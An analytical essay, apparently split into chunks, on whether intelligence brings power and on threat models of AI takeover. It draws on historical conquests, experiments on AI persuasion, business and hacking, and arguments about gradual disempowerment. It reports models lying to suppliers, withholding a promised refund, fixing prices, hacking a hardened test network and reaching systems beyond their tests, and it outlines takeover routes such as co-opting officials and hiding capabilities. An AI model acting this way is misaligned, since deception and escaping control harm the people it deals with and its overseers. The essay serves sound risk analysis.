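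Some of the contrast between people and countries is statistical. Averaging over millions of people removes individual luck, so average scores and wealth can be strongly correlated across countries even if nobody affects anyone else. But averaging alone would not turn 1 percent per point into 6 percent. Either the spillovers are real or countries with high scores also differ in some other way that makes them rich.

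The second possibility is serious, and the data are poor. Many studies of national IQ use figures that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002. They had test results for only 81 of their 185 countries and estimated the others from neighbouring ones. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children with developmental disabilities in Spain. In 2010, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and estimated an average IQ of about 80, compared with Lynn's estimate of near 70. They criticised how Lynn had left out samples with higher scores, and doubted that the tests measured the same thing in Africa as in Europe.

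International school tests are more reliable and also correlate with economic growth, but the correlation does not show which causes the other. Wealth pays for schools, food and medicine, all of which raise test scores. Average IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Political institutions can also matter more than everything else. North and South Korea were one country until 1945, and the South has since become far richer than any difference in ability between their people at that time could explain. Jones's idea that intelligence has large spillovers is plausible, and the experiments on cooperation give it some independent support, but the figure of 6 percent per IQ point is not a reliable measure of their size.

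If even part of the effect is real, it matters more for AI than the modest correlation among individuals. A country can raise its average ability only slowly, but a company can run as many copies of its best model as its chips allow, making every member of the group as capable as the best one. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", without any single AI outthinking the world. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site replied that this should reassure nobody. Another reader, commenting on a copy of the essay, pointed out that human societies divide abilities among different people, such as physicists who know what is technically possible and politicians who know how to get people to do it. Thousands of copies of one AI might each have both abilities.

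Jones's evidence is about prosperity, though, which doesn't necessarily bring control over others. Switzerland is one of the richest countries in the world, but it doesn't govern other countries. Likewise, firms full of AI workers could produce most of the world's goods while their owners and governments still decided what the firms did.

### Humans and chimpanzees

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. There are eight billion humans, spread across every continent, and perhaps 300,000 wild chimpanzees, living in forests that people could clear. Most people who argue that a more intelligent species will rule a less intelligent one have this comparison in mind. The gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees is much larger than the gap between any two people.

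The timing is a problem for the argument. Our species is about 300,000 years old. For roughly 96 percent of that time, people lived by hunting and gathering, and there were probably never more than several million of them. They had brains like ours but no writing, metal tools or cities. If intelligence alone brought dominance, it took a very long time. David Chapman, the author of the online book *Better without AI*, uses this history to argue that we should worry about power instead of intelligence.

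The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans succeed because they copy skills from one another and improve them over many generations, so that a society comes to know far more than any one member could discover. In the Amazon, for example, people make bitter cassava safe to eat by grating, washing and boiling it over several days, which removes cyanide. A person who skipped a step might notice nothing wrong for years. Probably no one worked out the whole procedure alone, and those who use it often cannot say why it works.

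In 2004 Henrich described this process with a simple model. Everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most do somewhat worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of these. The average change in skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

In Henrich's model, a group's skill improves only if the number of learners is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), where α is how much skill the typical learner loses in copying and β is how much the results vary. If α is seven times β, for example, a group needs more than about 600 learners, and in a smaller group the skill gradually disappears. Henrich thought this had happened in Tasmania, where people seem to have stopped making bone tools and catching fish some time after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. Other researchers dispute this and think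 Tasmanians had good reasons to give up those activities. In the model, two groups of equally intelligent people can end up with very different technology because one has more members or copies more accurately.

A 2007 experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues fits Henrich's account. They gave the same tasks to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantities and cause and effect, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes about a third. Children of that age have had little time to absorb their culture, so the result suggests that humans start with a special talent for learning from others more than with better general reasoning.

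But this talent is itself a form of intelligence. Chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by books and tools, do not learn engineering. Culture alone also cannot explain why adult humans reason so much better than any ape. The most reasonable reading is that human minds made cumulative culture possible, and culture then produced most of the growth in human abilities over hundreds of thousands of years.

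An AI would not have to wait so long, because it starts with much of what that culture has written down. In Henrich's model, it would also benefit from a computer's ability to copy a skill without losing any of it. That makes α zero, so the formula gives growth even with a single learner. A larger group would still improve faster, but no group would be too small to keep its skills.

The comparison with chimpanzees applies only partly to AI. Chimpanzees never had access to human culture, while people will have the same libraries as the AI and AI tools of their own. People also build AI systems, supply their electricity, and test them for hostile intentions before release, and chimpanzees never had that kind of control over humans. Humans gained control over chimpanzees only after they knew far more than chimpanzees did. An AI that inherits human knowledge starts out roughly level with the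 people opposing it, and would need to get well ahead of them before the comparison applied.

### Small forces that seized large societies

Some humans have taken over large societies with very few followers. Writers on AI risk often cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas as examples. In a 2020 essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treated these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover, because the conquerors won without overwhelming force at the start.

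Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other people who resented Aztec rule made up most of the army that took the city. Smallpox had reached the city in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac and a large part of the population. Steel swords, horses and cannon gave the Spaniards only a limited advantage in battle, since the Aztecs had driven them out of the city in June 1520 and killed hundreds of them. Cortés also received hundreds of fresh soldiers and new supplies from the Spanish Caribbean.

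Francisco Pizarro had only 168 men when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in 1532. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed an earlier emperor and set off a civil war between two of his sons, which Atahualpa had just won. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting and seized him. The empire depended so heavily on its ruler's orders that its armies did not attack while he was a prisoner. Many of the Incas' subjects then sided with the Spaniards. Even so, a revolt in 1536 came close to retaking Cusco, and the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

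In both cases the Spaniards benefited from relevant knowledge, but there is no evidence that they were cleverer than the Aztecs or Incas, so neither conquest should be credited to greater intelligence. Cortés had interpreters, above all the Nahua woman Malintzin, who helped him find out which peoples hated the Aztecs and bargain with them. Pizarro knew how Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor Moctezuma hostage, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of Mexico. Intelligence mattered most in choosing allies and deciding when to strike, which took good judgement. Disease, which nobody planned, also contributed a great deal to both conquests.

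People also remember these expeditions because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528 with similar weapons and ambitions, and four of them survived. Their horses and steel were of little use without food, reliable guides or local allies.

The conquests show that a society can fall to an attacker with far fewer people and much less wealth. They also show one way around Patel's point about authority, since Pizarro did not need the Incas to trust him once he had captured Atahualpa, whom they obeyed. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for helping Cortés, and they could hardly have foreseen three centuries of Spanish rule. An AI could similarly try to win over one side in a human conflict, or gain influence over a few officials whose orders others follow. But a modern state has protections that Atahualpa lacked, since it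 has several centres of authority, keeps watch on its rivals, and can learn from events elsewhere within hours.

### Extrapolating beyond the human range

Predicting the power of a superintelligence from these data requires extending a curve far past its last point, and the available curves differ. If the Swedish plateau continued, more intelligence would not raise earnings, whereas if the Finnish and Norwegian curve continued, each further gain in intelligence would raise them by more than the one before. Researchers do not yet agree on the shape of the curve within the human range, so it makes little sense to choose one for minds outside it.

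The highest score on the Swedish scale goes to everyone in the top 4 percent, or above an IQ of about 126. The data therefore cannot distinguish a bright lawyer from a once-in-a-century mathematician, or show what happens at levels of intelligence above both.

People also differ from one another less than they would differ from an AI. Every politician in Dal Bó's data has one body, works at human speed, and needs years to learn a profession. No human data show what happens when somebody can work a hundred times faster or be in a thousand offices at once. Human data are more informative about the voters, boards and armies that an AI seeking control would also have to deal with. These groups give authority to people who seem steady and responsible, and rarely to the best scorer on a written test.

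Intelligence could also be uncorrelated with power among humans and still give power to a mind with an ability that no human has. For example, if nobody in a country can break a certain cipher, its most intelligent citizens can read no more of the secret messages than anyone else, but the first mind able to break the cipher will be able to read them all.

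## Experiments on AI persuasion, business and hacking

Records of human careers cannot show what a machine with unusual abilities would achieve, but researchers can test some of those abilities directly. They have run experiments on four of the six "cognitive superpowers" on Bostrom's list: social manipulation, economic productivity, strategizing and hacking. These experiments use a much lower standard than Bostrom's, which is to outdo the rest of civilisation. They test, for example, whether an AI can change a stranger's mind, keep a shop in profit or break into one network.

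### Persuasion against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human stranger or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Participants were randomly assigned a human or an AI and weren't told which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

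The human side included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 came back for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
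|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

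This is closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to a deeper understanding of people. It may also leave little room for improvement within a single conversation, because six replies of 294 words take about seven minutes to read at a normal pace, half of a 14-minute chat. An AI could still hold a million such chats at once, which no team of canvassers could.

In a fourth study, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

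Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more generous than the control group when they received a new £1 bonus.

### Covert persuasion

Participants in those studies had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to secret manipulation. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single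 openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. The gap is smaller on the researchers' finer scale, where the open conversation's effect was about 11 times as large (0.36 versus 0.034 standard deviations). The open conversation also came last, so its effect had less time to fade.

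Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, similarly distinguish getting people to receive a message from getting them to accept it. Suppose an open conversation moves people by 21 points, but only one person in twenty agrees to have one. Average opinion across the whole population would then move by about 1 point, the same as in the covert experiment.

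So neither method seems able to control what a country thinks, though a small shift could still decide a close election. If half of all voters used the same chatbot and it changed the votes of 1 percent of its users, half a percent of all voters would switch sides, and the gap between two candidates would change by one percentage point. That would be a serious abuse of power by whoever controlled the chatbot, but the winner would still be a human politician whom voters could later remove.

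The results are less reassuring about manipulation of a few chosen people. An AI could get help from inside an organisation without changing average opinion. If each of 50 employees had a 2 percent chance of agreeing to help, independently of the others, the chance that at least one agreed would be about 64 percent. But most employees would refuse, and any of them could report the attempt. No experiment here tests this kind of persuasion, in which the stakes are high and the listener has been trained to be suspicious.

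### Whether more capable models persuade better

Newer models seem to be better at persuasion. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, was about as good as 20 experienced debaters, winning 51.2 percent of 100 formal debates against them. The models from 2025 and 2026 that Hackenburg's team tested were clearly better than world champions. The comparison is rough, because independent raters judged the formal debates, whereas the later study measured changes in listeners' opinions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found large differences among seven leading models, with Anthropic's Claude models doing best. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

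Persuasion does not depend only on general ability, though. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment with nearly 77,000 people, in which model size was not the main source of persuasiveness. With extra training, very small models could be as persuasive as very large ones. If that remains true, a superintelligence would not be the only persuasive AI, and small models could argue against it.

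All of these tests may miss methods that nobody has thought of yet. Hackenburg's team told the AI to provide a lot of information because earlier research had found that this strategy worked best. A much more capable system might find a better strategy for itself, but so far there is no evidence that one exists.

### Running a business

In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers by chat, and paid people to fill the shelves. It lost money. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It once told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blazer and a tie.

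Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025, with newer models, better software for tracking costs and customers, and another AI acting as chief executive. The shop then made a profit in most weeks. The improvement seems to have come partly from the software and procedures. The AI chief executive helped less than Anthropic had hoped, since it approved most requests for lenient treatment. The AI running the shop was still easy to fool. When the *Wall Street Journal* put a version in its newsroom, journalists used forged documents to convince it that its board had suspended the chief executive. It gave away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and lost hundreds of dollars.

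Vending-Bench, a simulation from the company Andon Labs, makes it easier to compare models. The AI starts with $500 and a vending machine, and has to find suppliers, order goods and set prices. In the first version, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied enormously between runs. In one, it wrongly decided the business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

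The second version, released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers. The best model at its release finished with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Unlike earlier models, these mostly stayed coherent over long runs, but they still made far less than the around $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could make. These scores predate the models of autumn 2026, which may do much better.

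Part of the improvement came from dishonesty. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers about their competitors' prices. Such lies are profitable in a simulation that ends after a year and has no courts. A real shop that behaved this way might lose its customers, its suppliers or its licence.

### Negotiation and strategy

In 2022, Meta tested its program Cicero's ability to negotiate by having it play the board game Diplomacy online. Seven players compete for control of Europe and make private agreements that nobody has to keep. Cicero combined a planning program, which predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's, with a language model that wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 games against 82 people, it scored an average of 25.8 percent, more than twice their average of 12.4 percent, and ranked in the top tenth of those who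 had played more than once.

Cicero may have owed its success more to its moves than to its negotiating. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied more games between Cicero and people, and found that it was strong at tactics but worse than people at deceiving and persuading. This weakness was a limitation of its 2022 language model, and the persuasion experiments suggest that current models would be far better at negotiating.

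Later tests have mostly set AI systems against one another. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then carried out more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better overall, while dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share for themselves. Because the contestants supplied only the instructions, the competition shows which bargaining styles work but provides little evidence about whether a more intelligent agent wins. In a version of Vending-Bench with several competing machines, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices and sent them to expensive suppliers. That took some strategic skill, but its rivals were also language models, which may be easier to mislead than experienced shopkeepers.

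Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models reasoned at length about deception and about what the other side believed. In about 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The study is a warning against letting such systems advise governments, but it had no human players for comparison, so it doesn't show that the models were better strategists than people.

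### Breaking into a hardened network

The most striking results are in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weakness for the AI to find. The models worked without human help.

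| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. All 12 attempts succeeded, so the true success rate is very likely above 78 percent. Progress has also been fast. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

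Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models some access they should not have had.

The missing safeguards matter a great deal for judging what a criminal could do with the public version, but less for premise 3, in which an AI acts against its developer's wishes, perhaps on computers where nobody has installed those safeguards. The effect of the head start is harder to assess without repeating the test on a corrected network.

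The lack of defenders is probably the most important of the three. Suppose a security team has a 10 percent chance of noticing an intruder in each hour. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would have about a 1 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time the chance would be 20 percent, and at its fastest time 57 percent. Speed therefore helps an attacker a lot even without more skill, although a faster attack might also be easier to notice in any given hour.

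Real defenders vary in how well they detect and contain attacks. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which testers from the US government's cybersecurity agency attacked two organisations that run critical infrastructure. The testers gained far-reaching control of both networks, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Adding defenders to the British test would have made it harder, but how much harder would have depended on how capable those defenders were.

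In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another set of hacking tests that includes challenges on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "elite" category. This suggests that the perfect score on Zero Energy had more to do with the difficulty of that network than with an ability to break into anything.

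### Opponents, institutions and time

People trying to stop a takeover would change their behaviour once they saw what the AI was doing. The journalists who ruined the newsroom shop did this on a small scale, trying new stories until one worked. But adapting does not always help. The debaters studied the AI that had beaten them and then made about 50 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved too little to rule out chance.

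Institutions also respond, though more slowly than individuals. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments when the Zero Energy results appeared. Published tests give defenders such warnings, but a hostile AI would have good reason to hide its abilities until it needed them. Warnings also help only if organisations act on them, and replacing old equipment can take years.

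Most of the experiments last minutes or hours, while a takeover might require months of behaving consistently towards people who talk to each other. Vending-Bench covers a year, but only in simulated time and with simulated people. Nobody has measured whether an AI that talks to the same person every week for a year gains more influence over them or becomes less convincing as its claims turn out to be wrong. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power found in studies has not shown up in the real world, even though every political campaign has access to the technology.

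The experiments also end once the AI succeeds, so they don't measure whether it could keep any power it gained. A person who gives 20 pence to charity has not agreed to take orders from whoever asked for it, and a company whose network has been hacked can disconnect it and restore its backups. Power that comes from authority lasts only while people keep obeying. A more informative test would give the AI control of a simulated organisation and measure how long it kept that control once the staff knew about it and were trying to take it back.

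## What deployed AI has changed, and how control can pass to it

More than a billion people use AI, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. If capable AI easily gained control, we might expect to see signs by now in economic figures or in who makes important decisions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will change the economy slowly, and that people can decide how much control it gets.

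### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, with people and organisations still in charge.

This timetable comes from a theory of how technologies spread. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by people and organisations. Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from legal research. A new language model is an invention, a research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

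Diffusion is usually the slowest of these because people have to change how they work. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of factories, which took about 40 years to electrify. Owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory so that each machine had its own motor.

Organisations also adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. One of the essay's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Laws and institutions add further delays, which better technology may not shorten. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

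AI companies can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people don't necessarily use a model once they have access to it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Barriers to use can also fall quickly. Use of ChatGPT's reasoning models rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically.

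Unreliability is another barrier. A company can hand tasks to an agent that always succeeds at the same 70 percent of them, but if the agent succeeds 70 percent of the time and might fail at any task, someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Some of the models of autumn 2026, which came after those tests, were much more consistent.

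### Capability, power and who decides

Narayanan and Kapoor think people confuse capability with power when they use the word "intelligence". They define power as the ability to change one's environment. Like Grace and Henrich, they think humans get their power more from shared knowledge and tools than from their brains. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan thinks the important contest is between people who use AI and AI that acts alone, both of which benefit from a better model.

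*Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains the essay's two contrasting accounts of how people might lose control. In the account Narayanan and Kapoor reject, AI inevitably gains power as it becomes more capable, so safety depends on giving it the right goals. In their own account, somebody has to give a capable system power, and institutions can intervene before that happens. For example, a company can limit an AI's access to what its task requires, keep records of what it does, and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control. Narayanan compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who decides where the load goes while the crane does the lifting.

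Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to premise 3 relies mainly on people's choices about how much power to give AI, while Dean Ball's relies on the many steps of a takeover that thinking cannot shorten. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weaker where people have strong reasons to give AI more power.

In a later guide to their position, they say that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan's example is the 10 to 15 years that clinical trials of a new treatment can take. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended AI research. It also says that existing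 institutions "need serious reforms" but are still a source of stability.

There is already some evidence against their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the Save the Children experiment, AI was better than professional canvassers at raising donations, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice.

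### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AI systems. A company could pay people to record themselves doing almost any job and train a model on the recordings. If that worked for every job, the crane operator would be as replaceable as the people who once carried the loads. Chess gives some support to this argument. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a person working with a program could beat a program alone, but today's programs gain almost nothing from human help. Narayanan and Kapoor think few tasks are like chess in this respect.

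A different reply, the 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the changes may be gradual but argues that this would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. It expects AI to spread over years instead of decades, but concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the job market in 2035. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* adds that the profit motive and the race between the United States and China will drive organisations to overcome some of the obstacles.

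An EA Forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, finds a tension in Narayanan's account of the future, in which AI takes over most of the decisions that someone like Tim Cook made as head of Apple. The post compares this with the Industrial Revolution, when people moved from physical to mental work, and asks what they would move to if machines did the mental work. The tension matters for control because a chief executive who approves thousands of decisions without understanding them has only nominal authority. But Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whatever the AI's goals, and says preventing it will take hard political work.

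### Economic effects so far

So far AI has affected the American economy mainly by increasing demand, through spending on data centres and a stock market boom. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates the effect of building data centres using the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not add to American GDP. The construction boom has therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent together with the rise in share prices. Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, warns that this is only one model, and the estimate also leaves out any productivity gains from AI. He sees signs of such gains but calls them "debatable and not large".

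In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve economists similarly found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom* reports that output per hour grew by roughly 2.5 percent in the year to early 2026, but that a broader measure of productivity, adjusted for how hard firms were working their existing staff and equipment, grew by only 0.07 percent.

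Furman nevertheless rates the technology highly. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of the work his 35-person White House staff did. If he is right, the contrast with the national figures is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it suggests that capability is not what is limiting economic gains. Furman also told the Chinese outlet Yicai that perhaps 10 percent of firms had found ways to use AI that clearly raised productivity (Feng 2026, *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*). Other firms, he said, were losing productivity while they experimented, and most had not yet used AI on a large scale.

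Furman expects AI to help raise annual productivity growth from 1.5 percent to about 2.5 percent, not to the 10 percent some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Over ten years, 2.5 percent growth would raise output per hour by 28 percent, while 10 percent growth would raise it by 159 percent.

Call centres are a good place to look for jobs lost to AI, since chatbots can do much of the work. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, a decline that AI may be causing. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. But the Philippine industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times'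 *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

The most capable models are only months old, so these figures are weak evidence about their eventual effects. But the figures do count against the idea that a capable system transforms an economy as soon as it exists. AI companies are the main exception, because their staff build the tools, understand them and need little outside permission to use them. Even there, writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, by Narayanan's estimate. The rest includes working out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result.

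### Driverless cars and cyberattacks

Institutions can limit a capable AI system, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. It did so after one of the cars tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, even though Waymo's cars have a lower injury rate than human drivers. Fortune reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Kapoor and colleagues criticise resistance to self-driving cars as protecting the status quo at the expense of progress, so they don't think every such limit is wise.

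California could act quickly because everyone can see the cars, one company operates them, and that company needs a permit. None of this applies to criminals, who can adopt a new tool without answering to customers or regulators. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the spring's daily rate, and investigators think many of the breaches involved AI. In several tests during 2026, AI models also entered real systems outside the test that their developers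 had not meant them to reach.

So the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe protect much less against misuse than against hasty adoption by hospitals or banks. But the attacks have not given anyone control of a society. The British agency said the attacks used familiar methods, only faster and more cheaply, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

### Gradual disempowerment

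People could also lose control without any attack. In gradual disempowerment, they hand over functions one at a time because AI does each of them better or more cheaply. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if no AI system sought power. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
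2. People influence them through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work, people are needed less. Their deliberate choices also count for less, since people without wages have less to spend.
4. The systems then drift away from what people want. Where harming people is already profitable, AI does it more efficiently.
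5. The drift spreads from one system to another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, so they cannot reverse the process.

The table shows what people gain from being needed, and how AI could end the need.

| What institutions need from people | What people gain from it | What could replace it |
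|---|---|---|
| Work | Wages, and the power to strike | AI labour |
| Taxes | Public services and a say in government | Taxes on AI profits |
| Soldiers, police and officials | Some protection, because these people can refuse orders | Automated weapons, surveillance and administration |
| People to hold and pass on ideas | Some protection from ideas that destroy their followers | AI that creates and spreads ideas |

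Kulveit and colleagues take their evidence about taxes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These governments don't depend on taxing citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal, so they have less reason to listen to everyone else.

Competition drives the transfer of control to AI. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One lets AI make its decisions without human review and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other requires review and grows by 5 percent. After 20 years, the first firm is about 2.5 times as large as the second and has 72 percent of their combined business. Its owners' ordinary business decision has put AI in control of most of that business, without the AI having to seize anything. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments, since a country that keeps people in charge of its defence or economic planning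 may fall behind one that does not.

The obvious remedies can also make people more dependent. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they rely on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but lose their influence, and a worse one, in which AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

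### Objections to gradual disempowerment

A government can respect people's rights and respond to their needs even when it doesn't depend on their work or taxes. Pensioners in many democracies no longer work, but they vote, and governments spend heavily on them. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before the oil was found. But in both cases human officials count the votes and human police obey the courts, so these examples are less reassuring about a state that has automated those jobs too.

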